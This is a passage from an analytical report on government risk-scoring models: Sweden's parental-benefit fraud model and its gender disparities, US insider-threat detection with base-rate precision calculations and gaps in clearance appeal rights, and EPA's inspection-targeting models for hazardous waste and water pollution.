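People with a foreign background, no degree or a low income were more likely to face an unfounded investigation, but the model's precision was higher for them. An agency that looked only at precision could therefore deny that it was treating them unfairly. It could not use that defence for women, who did worse on all three measures. The random sample suggested that women made no more mistakes than men, so different base rates do not explain the result. But the sample included only about 590 women and 460 men, so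 it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

The model picked about one applicant in 190, so any one mother was unlikely to be picked. The reporters could not tell why it picked more women, because they never saw the model or the facts it used. They also could not check whether women with a foreign background fared worst, because the data came in separate sets that could not be combined.

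A "mistake" in these data could be fraud or an honest error. Försäkringskassan estimates that parents wrongly receive SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) of this benefit a year and that more than half of that is fraud. It based the estimate on a random sample of applications and counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without establishing intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. A threshold of four days would have cut the share to just over 6%. The agency would not explain why it chose two days, saying the information would help fraudsters, and it used the risk of fraud to justify keeping the model secret.

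### The agency's reply and the regulator

Försäkringskassan had rejected the inspectorate's findings in 2018, but it did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected more often is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This argument is unconvincing because the investigation itself burdens people who have done nothing wrong. The agency had its own procedure for checking that selection was fair. When Lighthouse Reports asked why it needed one if selection did no harm, the agency replied only that the procedure was "appropriate".

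The procedure is also very lenient. The agency first compares each group's share of the model's selections with its share of a random sample. A group fails if its share of the selections is at least double or at most half its share of the sample, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. The agency then checks whether the failing group's share of all selections is within 10 percentage points of its share of the correct ones. If it isn't, the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

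Lighthouse Reports applied these rules to the 2017 data. Only people with degrees failed the first check, because their share had halved, but they passed the second. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of selections could have fallen almost to 22% without failing the first check. At that level, the model would have picked about 3.5 women for every man.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, began an inquiry into Försäkringskassan's model in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites an article that Lighthouse Reports published in November 2024. Försäkringskassan replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. In November 2025, IMY closed the case because the processing had ended (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). It therefore never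 decided whether the scoring had been lawful, and people whom Försäkringskassan had wrongly investigated got no finding to rely on.

The agency told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI law. It added that it now receives absence data from employers and expects the data to be fairly accurate. Försäkringskassan's June 2026 progress report, *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans*, includes a section on using employers' information to improve checks.

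An employer's record can show whether a particular parent was at work on a day they claimed to be caring for a child. That is much better evidence of an incorrect claim than the parent's resemblance to others who made mistakes. But employers make mistakes too, so the parent still needs a chance to correct the record before losing any money.

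## Insider-threat detection among United States government staff

The United States government checks its own staff through continuous vetting and user activity monitoring. In continuous vetting, computers search criminal, financial and other records for events, such as an arrest, involving people who hold security clearances or positions of trust. User activity monitoring logs what people do on government computers, and analysts look for signs that someone is misusing their access.

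Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, define insider threats as people with authorised access who could harm an organisation or national security, whether deliberately or by accident. They say that a few cases gave momentum to efforts to detect such people, including the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden and the murder of 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, by an army major. They also found that agencies had no common definition of an insider threat. This is a problem for anyone training a model, because the model needs past cases that investigators have labelled consistently, and a leaker, a gunman and a clerk who clicks on a malicious link behave very differently.

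### Record checks and activity logs

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances about every five years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background checks, stopped offering nearly all of these reinvestigations in June 2026. By then, continuous vetting covered 78% of the people it will eventually cover, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform.

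The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets vetting policy for national security staff, listed seven kinds of records in 2020 that the automated checks cover: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records. When a check produces an alert, DCSA staff decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* explains that investigators then gather facts and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps the clearance. In one example from the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War), an alert in July 2021 revealed an arrest warrant for attempted murder one day after the incident, which a periodic reinvestigation might have taken years to find.

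These checks are mostly data matching. An alert can be wrong, for example because it concerns someone with a similar name, but staff can usually confirm or dismiss it with a court file or bank statement. The system's own records can also be wrong. In January 2026, DCSA had to correct records after a software release wrongly marked people as no longer enrolled.

User activity monitoring has a separate legal basis. An executive order of October 2011 directed agencies with access to classified information to set up insider-threat programmes, according to ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission*, and minimum standards followed a year later. The Department of Defense's *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024) requires each part of the department to run a "hub" that combines monitoring data with other information, which can include personnel, payroll and disciplinary files. It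 also provides for collecting and sharing "any data generated by any user of any DoD network".

Monitoring began with classified networks, but recent policy also covers unclassified ones. An August 2023 Pentagon memorandum ordered a stand-down of monitoring on the department's main unclassified network. The 2024 rules replaced that memorandum and call for monitoring standards on both types of network. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF Insider Threat Program for User Activity Monitoring (UAM)* (May 2026) asked companies what they could offer for both.

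### How far the government uses machine learning

A 2017 blog series by the IBM Center for The Business of Government suggested using machine learning to analyse employees' emails and social media posts and detect stress from life events, even those they had not mentioned. It also warned that such systems could produce many false positives.

There is much less evidence of actual use. In Defense One's *The Pentagon may need machines to help stop insider threats* (2024), Gurpreet Bhatia, a senior Pentagon cybersecurity official, described "some behavior analytics" as already switched on. That phrase could refer to a trained model or to a fixed limit on downloads. The National Security Agency's guidance *Visibility and Analytics Pillar* describes security staff configuring rules that flag unusual logins and data transfers, which is closer to a rule-based system than to a trained model.

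DCSA was still investigating AI for continuous vetting in April 2024, according to CDO Magazine's *DCSA to Harness AI for Federal Vetting Expansion* (2024). In August 2025 MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that James Shappell, director of the agency's insider-threat centre, was building a system to sort warning signs for analysts. The system would link the agency's data to two established tools for assessing the risk of workplace violence and terrorist radicalisation. MeriTalk reported that a colleague, Andrew Lochli, later told a conference that the agency had to "start finding technical solutions" for combining its information.

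By June 2026 another DCSA official, Mark Nehmer, was describing AI that makes "little tiny decisions" and gives a human analyst a package of evidence, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). He didn't name the systems. Small decisions can still matter, because if the software leaves out the document that explains a suspicious payment, the analyst may never look for it.

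Thirty-nine agencies use eVetting, a service that already decides cases without manual review. The Performance Accountability Council describes it as automating "the adjudication of less complex cases". It could well be a rule-based system. Since its purpose is to get people to work sooner, it presumably approves simple cases and leaves doubtful ones to staff. If so, its typical error would be to approve someone who shouldn't be trusted.

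In a more serious allegation, Reuters reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that political appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to look for messages hostile to him or President Trump. The agency said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but denied using it in personnel decisions made with Musk's team. That answer did not rule out message scanning. Searching for disloyal opinions differs from insider-threat detection, but both could use the same logs.

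### Scoring one employee's week

An insider-threat detection system on a government network first turns each employee's logs into features, which are numbers that summarise activity over a session, a day or a week, such as the number of files opened. In *Machine learning based Insider Threat Modelling and Detection*, Le and Zincir-Heywood (2019) calculated 1,092 features for each person's week, including counts, such as emails sent or logins after hours, and averages, such as email size. They also added details of the person's job for context.

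An anomaly detector compares the new week with a baseline of normal behaviour. A simple version measures how far a feature x lies from its usual average μ, in units of its usual spread σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If Dana opens an average of 40 files a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and opens 90 in the last week of the financial year, her z-score is 5, which is very unusual for her. But her whole team may be just as busy that week, in which case her count would be ordinary compared with theirs. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether she is flagged, before any analyst is involved.

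A trained classifier, by contrast, learns from employees whom investigators have already labelled normal or malicious, and estimates which group a new week of activity resembles. Le and Zincir-Heywood argue that classifiers can achieve much higher precision than anomaly detectors. They also propose using analysts' verdicts on alerts to improve the model, which could repeat the problem the Dutch tax authority faced when it trained a model on its own referrals.

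In either design, an analyst then looks through the flagged person's activity for an explanation. Illness, a new role or a deadline can change how someone works. In Dana's case, the analyst needs to know when the financial year ends, and an analyst at a hub far from her office may not think of that.

### Where the 98% figure came from

Researchers can rarely get logs from real insider cases, so many use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It contains 18 months of simulated web, email, login, file and device records for a fictional company. The normal activity is modelled on anonymous staff at a defence contractor, and the simulated insiders follow scripts drawn from real cases.

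*Classifier Suites for Insider Threat Detection* (Noever, 2019) tested 88 algorithms on this dataset. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did best, and some were over 98% accurate. The result is now old, and it was never a good guide to how well the algorithms would perform in a workplace.

The first difficulty is the high number of threats in the data. Noever chose the one version of the dataset in which about 7% of the 1,000 employees turned malicious, whereas the other versions have only a handful of malicious employees. He then balanced the data so that each of five classes (normal employees, people who had left, leakers, thieves and saboteurs) had the same number of monthly records, which made three in five of the records malicious. With a smaller balanced set of 50 records, accuracy was 94%.

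Balancing can also make a test too easy. Noever increased the number of malicious records before dividing the data into training and test portions. If the extra records were copies or close variants of existing ones, some would have ended up in both, and the algorithms would have been tested partly on examples they had already seen.

In the same paper, Noever also tested simpler methods, with poorer results. He took six warning signs from an industry list, ranked all 18,000 monthly records by each sign, and checked the top 100. Between 84% and 100% were false positives. Ordinary employees also visited job sites, emailed competitors and worked outside normal hours. He reports similar failures with real cases. The FBI's indicators correctly flagged only 5% of 65 spies, and its first predictive models did worse than chance.

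Noever's features included the sentiment of a person's emails, scored from a list of positive and negative words, and their gender, guessed from their first name. Sentiment helped the algorithms, while gender was the least useful of the 17 features. Using either on real staff would be hard to justify. A score based on angry words would rise for people with grievances, including legitimate ones about their agency.

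### One million employees and a hundred threats

If a model scored 1,000,000 staff, 100 of whom were real threats, and it had 99% recall and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 99 threats and 9,999 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred alerts would be correct. The model's overall accuracy would be 99%, compared with 99.99% for a program that flagged nobody.

Le and Zincir-Heywood published enough detail to repeat this calculation with measured error rates. They trained their models on data from the first half of the period for at most 400 of the 2,000 simulated employees, and tested them on later weeks. About 5% of the employees were malicious at some point. The last column below applies each model's recall and false-positive rate to a hypothetical million staff, 100 of whom are threats.

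| Model and period scored | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the study | Precision at 100 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, weekly | 93.2% | 8.4% | 28% | 0.1% |
| Neural network, weekly | 78.2% | 2.45% | 53% | 0.3% |
| Random forest, daily | 79.7% | 0.31% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Random forest, weekly | 69.5% | 0.01% | 99.6% | 41% |

The share of the daily random forest's flags that are correct falls from nine in ten to one in 40, although the model is unchanged. The weekly version still looks useful, but the estimate is fragile because it rests on so few false positives. With 1,901 normal employees, a false-positive rate of 0.01% amounts to roughly one person wrongly flagged across the five runs of the test. If the true rate were 0.05%, precision at 100 threats per million would drop from 41% to 12%.

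The recall figures are probably optimistic as well. About a third of the malicious employees were in the training data, and the others followed the same four scripts. The test therefore mostly measured whether a model could recognise scripts from its training data, whereas a real insider might do something that matches none of them.

Such a model can be useful despite its low precision. If an analyst could dismiss a false alert in two hours, the 10,098 alerts in the example would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about eleven people. A government might accept that workload to find 99 spies. But a system that scores people every month would produce twelve times as many alerts. If each month's errors were independent, about 11% of innocent staff would be flagged at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on people with unusual jobs or hours, so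 fewer people would be affected, but some would face one inquiry after another.

An analyst who has closed a hundred false alerts may also read the next one less carefully. It matters more to employees whether an alert can affect them before someone has checked it. The NSA's guidance describes staff isolating an account after an alert that an intruder may be using it. Isolating the account is sensible if someone has stolen the password, but if the only evidence were Dana's own unusual file count, it would stop her from working in the busiest week of her year.

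### From an alert to a lost job

According to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 vetting alerts in one recent quarter. The department rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, and the average review took 13 days. If the alerts arrived at a steady rate, about 71,000 were open at any time.

Alert counts are hard to compare because agencies seem to count different things. In *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a job site for people with clearances calculates that continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, 500,000 alerts in a quarter would require about 44 million employees, so Homeland Security must be counting many alerts that never lead to action.

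Alerts that need a proper investigation are rarer, but they are accumulating. DCSA's inventory of these cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The increase could be due to more misconduct, more enrolments or a shortage of investigators, and it is impossible to tell which from the total alone.

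An open alert can harm an employee's career even though the employee has nothing to appeal until the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reaches a decision. Contractors told a federal advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had stopped employees moving to new positions or programmes. The job site ClearanceJobs reports that companies have no reliable estimate of how long resolution will take. DCSA has had trouble contacting some employees, partly because they have changed jobs. The companies asked it to involve their security officers earlier, since these officers usually know how to reach the employee.

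Employees gain some rights if adjudicators decide to revoke their clearance. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, entitles them to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits. They can request the documents behind the decision, reply in writing, appear in person, appeal to a panel of at least three people, and have a lawyer at their own expense. An agency head can deny any of these rights if granting it would damage national security by revealing classified information. Contractors' employees can usually have a hearing before an administrative judge.

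These rights have two gaps. They apply when an agency denies or revokes a clearance, but not to an earlier suspension, which can keep someone from their job for months while the investigation continues. The written explanation covers the reason for the decision, so it need not mention the alert that started the inquiry. Similarly, Dutch parents appealed over missing receipts without knowing that a model had selected them.

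The standard of proof favours the agency. The government grants access only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and under guidelines that took effect in June 2017, adjudicators must resolve doubts in favour of national security. A false alert that leaves some doubt can therefore count against an employee, even if the investigation finds no wrongdoing.

Dismissal often follows, because the job requires the clearance. Federal employees can normally challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court limited these challenges in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, largely because of old criminal convictions. The court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review the reasons for the denial. The board could check whether the job required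 a clearance, whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures, and whether Egan could have transferred to other work.

Lower courts have allowed a narrow exception for complaints about how a clearance investigation began. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington said that an FBI employee could sue over a report that led to such an investigation, but only if colleagues with a discriminatory or retaliatory motive had reported something they knew was false. This exception would do little to help someone whom software flagged by mistake, since nobody would have lied.

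Whistleblowers have separate protection under PPD-19, a 2012 directive from President Obama that forbids officials to use a clearance decision to punish someone for a lawful disclosure. Congress put a similar ban into law in 2014. An employee can complain to their agency's inspector general and then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general, which can only make recommendations to the agency head. The Pentagon's insider-threat rules also require compliance with whistleblower protections. Detection software makes whistleblowers harder to protect, because gathering documents about misconduct can look much like preparing a leak. Rules against retaliation work best when someone intended to retaliate, but an analyst who follows up a high score in good faith has no such intention.

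### Who checks the programmes

The Pentagon's Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security writes its insider-threat policy, oversees the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) and assesses whether the programme works. The rules add some outside checks. The Pentagon's inspector general can choose to evaluate the programme, and a senior privacy official sets safeguards and independently oversees the intelligence support the programme receives.

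In December 2023, Congress repealed a requirement that inspectors general assess the effectiveness and fairness of their agencies' enhanced vetting programmes, according to Biometric Update. The Homeland Security inspector general then reviewed the department's progress in adopting the reforms instead. Progress is easier to measure than fairness, but it does not show how many employees the system wrongly suspected.

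The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has criticised vetting for years and put it on its list of high-risk government activities in 2018. In 2017 it recommended that ODNI develop measures of how well the automated checks perform, and MeriTalk reports a later finding that ODNI had still not assessed their performance. In February 2026, GAO reported that agencies were missing nearly all their targets for clearance speed and that the Pentagon was still developing an IT system it had begun in 2016. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GAO was pressing ODNI again that July.

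Agencies are more positive about continuous vetting. In a GAO survey, they said it reduced risk and saved money, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Report Says Trusted Workforce 2.0 Caused Enhancements, Challenges*. These are useful opinions from people who run the checks, but the employees who received the alerts might have answered differently.

The Performance Accountability Council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Its published figures mainly cover enrolment, speed and the number of alerts that revealed something new. The last figure does not measure precision, because an alert can reveal something new and still be irrelevant or about the wrong person.

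### Secrecy and false alerts

Agencies have a good reason for secrecy here, and a stronger one than in the welfare cases. A spy who knew exactly which activities a system measured and what its thresholds were could do serious damage. Agencies also have to protect the privacy of employees they investigated and cleared.

Secrecy removes the feedback that exposed other faulty systems. When HMRC stopped parents' Child Benefit, they noticed, and thousands telephoned. An employee whose score triggered an inquiry may never hear about it, and one whose promotion stalled may not know why. Employees who are unaware of an error in the logs of their work cannot correct it, and the same error could flag them again.

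Agencies could still measure false alerts privately, since analysts reach a conclusion about each alert they close. Missed threats are much harder to count. A benefits agency can check a random sample of unflagged claims, but if there were 100 threats among a million staff, investigators would have to examine 10,000 people to expect to find one. Authorised tests that imitate misuse would take less work but, like the CERT scripts, would cover only the threats that their designers had thought of.

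Continuous vetting looks for more common problems, such as arrests and debts. The old reinvestigations examined everyone, whether or not an alert had appeared, so their findings could have shown which of these problems the automated checks missed. DCSA saved a great deal of work by ending them in June 2026, but it also gave up much of that evidence. It could recover some by fully reinvestigating a small random sample each year.

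DCSA could publish the results without revealing any thresholds. It could report how many alerts of each broad type its staff found to be mistaken, how long alerts took to resolve and how many led to a suspension. Contractors asked in September for similar figures on types of alert and resolution times, and the agency said it was collecting more information.

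## Choosing which polluters to inspect in the United States

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a machine learning model to help choose which producers of hazardous waste to inspect. If the model ranks a well-run site too high, the firm has to go through an unnecessary inspection. If it ranks a leaking site too low, much of the harm falls on the neighbours, who have no part in the case and may never learn that a model was involved.

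### Ranking large producers of hazardous waste

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 regulates hazardous waste from production to disposal. EPA's model covers "large quantity generators", sites that produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or more than one kilogram of an especially dangerous kind called acute waste. EPA expects inspectors to visit a fifth of these sites in each state every year and so reach all of them within five years. State agencies do most of these inspections. From 2020 to 2024, EPA led 8% of the 8,800 inspections counted in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026).

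A University of Chicago research lab built the model after partnering with EPA in 2015. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018), by the lab's director, describes a random forest trained on each site's location, industry and past inspection results, including its record under other laws such as the Clean Air Act. The model gives every site a risk score, the likelihood that an inspection would find a severe violation of the hazardous-waste rules.

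The score does not measure how much waste could escape or how many people live nearby, so a remote warehouse and a metal-plating works beside a school could have the same score.

Inspectors keep a good deal of discretion. The University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab says the model informs EPA's choice of sites, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that EPA has given assurances that inspectors and scientists make the final enforcement decisions. Staff may also ignore a ranking they distrust. *The Robot Made Me Do It*, from J-PAL's winter 2026 funding round, summarizes a proposed trial to study this. Researchers would give inspectors access in stages to a similar model for air pollution and survey them before and after.

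In its 2025 inventory of AI uses, EPA classed the hazardous-waste model as high-impact, a federal label that brings extra duties such as testing and monitoring. Goldberg (2026) reports in *An Assessment Of EPA's Progress In Deploying Artificial Intelligence In Regulatory Decision-Making* that it was the only deployed use with that label. EPA gave the same label to a tool, not yet deployed, that searches documents, photos and videos for violations of the lead-paint rules. EPA also plans to have AI draft lead-paint enforcement actions, though staff would still decide whether a firm had broken the rules.

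A third tool, BriefCam, picks out segments of surveillance footage for EPA's special agents. EPA listed it as a pilot that was "presumed high-impact but not determined high-impact". EPA should publicly explain the distinction, since the footage could become evidence against someone.

EPA first published the 2025 list in its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* in February 2026. Until then, outsiders could not easily tell whether the hazardous-waste model was in use. J-PAL's *Increasing the Efficiency of Climate and Air Quality Regulation through Machine Learning*, a summary from a spring 2023 funding round, reported that EPA had already extended the model nationwide. But in an October 2025 strategy, EPA (2025) still called it a "proof-of-concept model", citing an August 2024 version of the inventory.

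### Where the 47% and 82% figures came from

EPA's partners have published several estimates of how much better the model is at finding violations. The two best-known, 47% and 82%, appear to come from different tests.

The researchers first tested the model on old records. They trained it on data from 2000 to 2013, used it to predict which sites would break the rules in 2014, and checked the predictions against that year's results. Greenstone reported that the model improved detection of severe violations by 50%. The abstract of the underlying study, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment*, gives a figure of 46%.

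A test on old records can score the model only on sites that someone inspected. The study's data represented about 2% of sites, and the result might not apply to the rest, according to its abstract. EPA regulators "remained unconvinced", according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, so the lab proposed testing the model's choices against EPA's own.

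Meckel (2019) reports in *Are Inspections Going to Waste* that EPA and the model each chose half of the sites to inspect in the field test. Greenstone's preliminary results showed severe violations in 22% of the inspections that EPA chose and 40% of those that the model chose, a relative increase of 82%. The study's abstract gives the increase as 79%.

The 47% figure appears in ACT-IAC's *Enforcement Targeting* (2022), a short entry from a non-profit that brings together government and the technology industry. The entry gives no method, but the figure is so close to 46% that it probably comes from the test on old records.

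| Source | Gain on old records | Gain in the field test |
|---|---|---|
| Greenstone | 50% | about 80% (40% against 22%) |
| Meckel | 50% | no result given |
| ACT-IAC | 47% (probably) | no result given |
| University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab | no figure given | 82% |
| *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* | 46% | 79% |

The field test is much better evidence, because inspectors went to the sites that the model picked. The comparison was fair only if they searched both sets of sites equally hard, which is easier to ensure when they don't know whether the model or EPA's staff picked a site. The staff may also have chosen some sites because an inspection was due under the five-year schedule. If so, the 22% understates how well the staff could have picked violators.

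Greenstone calculated that EPA could have used the model to find 214 more severe violators in its roughly 1,190 hazardous-waste inspections in the 2017 fiscal year (1,190 × (0.40 − 0.22)). This assumes that inspectors would keep finding violations at 40% of sites however far down the model's list they went. But the test used the model's top-ranked sites, and lower-ranked sites should yield fewer violations if the ranking works.

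The benefit also depends heavily on the states. EPA carried out 8% of the 8,800 inspections that the inspector general counted, or about 140 a year. With the same improvement in the success rate, EPA would find about 25 additional severe violators a year among those large producers. Greenstone reported that EPA planned to put the model into ECHO Gov, the government version of its enforcement database, so that state agencies could use it too.

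Neither test can show what share of all severe violators the model finds. In the field test, inspectors went to the sites that EPA or the model ranked high, so a site that both ranked low would not have appeared in the results.

### Sites with no record

Like the welfare models, this model has selective labels, because it can learn only from sites that have been inspected. If two metal-plating works both store leaking drums but inspectors have visited only one, the violation recorded there raises that site's score and leads to another inspection, while the other site still has no violations on record.

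Greenstone's slides include a simplified decision tree that sorts sites partly by whether they have violated the rules in the last five years. That criterion alone would group an uninspected site with a clean one. The tree also uses recent inspections, which helps separate the two, but there is still no data on what the missing inspections would have found.

The five-year schedule should limit this problem because it requires inspections at every large site, whatever its score. But of the 6,827 large sites that the EPA Office of Inspector General reviewed, 1,328 had no full on-site inspection from 2020 to 2024, while inspectors made about 3,300 repeat visits to others. The gap arose partly because EPA accepted off-site checks during much of the pandemic and let 15 states follow alternative plans, which can free inspectors to look at smaller producers.

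The uninspected sites produced only about 6% of the non-acute waste, which suggests that inspectors mostly missed smaller sites. But a count of sites can be misleading. In North Carolina, inspectors reached 99% of the 218 large producers, yet the two or three they missed generated about 40% of the non-acute waste. Those sites may have been safe. The inspector general did not investigate the causes of these gaps, so they can't be attributed to the model.

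### What a random inspection costs

As with benefit claims, an agency can estimate what its model misses by checking some sites at random. In an invented example, 100 untargeted inspections find 30 violations. If a model raises that by 82%, 100 targeted inspections find about 55. When the agency picks k of the 100 sites at random instead, the expected number of violations is:

0.546 × (100 − k) + 0.30 × k = 54.6 − 0.246k

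If the agency replaces 10 targeted inspections with random ones, the number of violations it finds falls from about 55 to about 52, or roughly a quarter of a violation fewer per random inspection. The actual loss should be smaller, because a sensible agency would give up the 10 targeted inspections with the lowest scores.

In return, the agency gets an unbiased check, but 10 inspections are too few to be much use on their own. If three of them found violations, the true rate among all sites could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. State and federal inspectors made about 1,760 visits a year to the large sites in the inspector general's review. If they chose the sites for a tenth of those visits at random nationwide, they could estimate a 30% violation rate to within about 7 percentage points each year.

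The agency could also use the results to train the next version of the model. *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections* describes such a design, which divides inspections between a statistical sample and a group chosen by risk. The agency uses results from the sample to predict how many violations inspectors will find at other sites and how long each visit will take, then ranks those sites by expected violations per hour of inspection.

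Random visits also give firms with low scores some reason to comply. A firm that knew it ranked near the bottom might otherwise decide that it could break the rules without being caught.

The purpose of finding more violations is to reduce harm. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety, assigned some inspections at random, researchers used the results to estimate that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. EPA would need similar evidence to know whether finding extra violations with its model reduces pollution.

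### Choosing a target under the Clean Water Act

In 2018 a Stanford team built a model to predict which facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection. In their simulation, sending inspectors to the riskiest facilities found over seven times as many violations as existing practice. It found about twice as many when the team gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept to each state's inspection budget.

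Three years later, *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021) examined which communities would benefit from such models. EPA wanted to halve the share of facilities in "significant noncompliance", its category for the most serious violations, by 2022. The researchers built prototype models and simulated which facilities EPA would target with them.

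Clean Water Act facilities report their own discharges, usually every month, so a model can learn from sites that inspectors have never visited. But the initiative counted only facilities with individual permits, which cover one particular discharger, and left out those with general permits, which cover many similar ones. Of the sewage treatment plants in the study, 42% had general permits. States differ in which type they issue, so the initiative could count one plant and leave out another that does the same job in a neighbouring state.

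Minority residents made up an average of 24% of the population around facilities with general permits and about 19% around those with individual permits (averaging the study's separate results for major and minor facilities). Excluding general permits therefore moved attention towards areas with fewer minority residents. EPA had a practical reason for leaving them out, because states did not yet have to send their discharge reports to the federal database. However, more than 10,000 of the 37,804 facilities with general permits were in significant noncompliance because they had failed to report, and a missing report does not show how much a facility is polluting.

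The researchers also compared two targets for a model. One was whether a facility would be in significant noncompliance because of its discharges, a yes-or-no question. In broad terms, that meant exceeding a limit by any amount four times in two quarters, or exceeding it twice by at least 40% for conventional pollutants or 20% for toxic ones. The other target was how far a facility would exceed its limits overall. For this, they added up its percentage overages p, after dividing each by the relevant threshold:

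E = Σ p(conventional) / 40 + Σ p(toxic) / 20

A facility 80% over its limit for nitrogen, a conventional pollutant, and 60% over its limit for a toxic metal would score 2 + 3 = 5. Under the yes-or-no target, it could count the same as a facility barely over a limit.

The two models chose the same number of facilities but agreed on only about half of them.

| Facilities chosen by predicting | Serious violation, yes or no | Total amount over limits |
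|---|---|---|
| In significant noncompliance | 97% | 87% |
| Average overage, all pollutants | 116% | 210% |
| Minority share of local population | 16.7% | 19% |
| People per square mile nearby | about 400 | nearly 700 |

Stanford HAI's *Assessing Regulatory Fairness Through Machine Learning* (2021) calls the shift away from minority communities a "powerful unintended effect". That phrase is too strong for a change of about two percentage points, particularly as local incomes hardly differed. The difference in population density was larger.

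A better argument for counting the amount of pollution is that violations vary greatly in size. Among 1,590 individual permits with nitrogen discharges and a serious violation, one permit accounted for 40% of the combined overage, while the half closest to their limits accounted for 1.8%. EPA could have halved the number of violators in this group by resolving the mildest cases and still left about 98% of the overage.

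Even the overage score does not measure harm. Benami and colleagues point out that the score is the same for a facility discharging 150 units of nitrogen against a limit of 100 and one discharging 1,500 units of phosphorus against a limit of 1,000. An agency concerned with public health would also need to know what is downstream of each facility.

### Contesting a choice of site

A firm can dispute a violation, but it has little chance of overturning the decision to inspect it. It can refuse entry and insist on a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety, the Supreme Court held that inspectors can get one by showing that they chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A model that scores every large producer by the same method might well meet that test. If inspectors find leaking drums, the drums are a hazard even if the score was unreliable.

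Firms still have some reason to ask about their scores, since an error in EPA's records could lead to repeated inspections. Bergeson & Campbell ask how EPA will record a model's influence on its priorities and what opportunity firms will have to understand that influence. People should also have a right to appeal when a system labeled high-impact decides against them. But AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register of what agencies report, shows a stated appeal process for only 16 of 445 high-impact federal systems. Agencies may have left the field blank for some systems that have one.

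An appeal process would not help residents near a site that the model wrongly ranked as safe, because there is no decision for them to appeal. American courts generally don't review an agency's choice not to take enforcement action. Residents can sue a polluter directly under the hazardous-waste law or the Clean Water Act, but they need evidence. Water polluters' own discharge reports can provide some. Large producers of hazardous waste report every two years on what they generate and where it goes, but these reports are unlikely to reveal a leaking drum, so residents near hazardous-waste sites depend more on inspections.

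Public records give outsiders a limited way to check EPA's work. ECHO, the public version of the agency's enforcement database, covers more than a million facilities and lets residents look up a site's inspections, violations and penalties. In June 2025, EPA released data linking each hazardous-waste inspection to the violations and enforcement that followed. EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, charts hazardous-waste inspections from 2005 to 2025, and how many found violations, in *Making America Polluted Again* (2026).

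These records show which sites inspectors neglected, but not whether a low score was the reason. To test the model, an auditor would need each site's score from before the inspection as well as the result. EPA could publish violation rates for sites with high, middle and low scores without naming any site. That would give residents some evidence of how often the model was wrong about low-scoring sites, provided inspectors visited enough of them.

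### Enforcement since 2025

Finding a violation often leads only to a warning. The 8,800 inspections in the inspector general's review led to 5,156 enforcement actions, only 535 of which included a penalty. Formal actions made up 17% of the total, and the rest were informal, such as a letter telling the firm to correct the problem.

In December 2025, EPA adopted a "compliance first" policy that emphasises helping firms follow the rules and deferring to state agencies. EPA (2026) reported that it concluded more civil cases in fiscal year 2025 than in any of the previous nine years. But that fiscal year ended in September, before the new policy, and some of those cases probably began with inspections much earlier.

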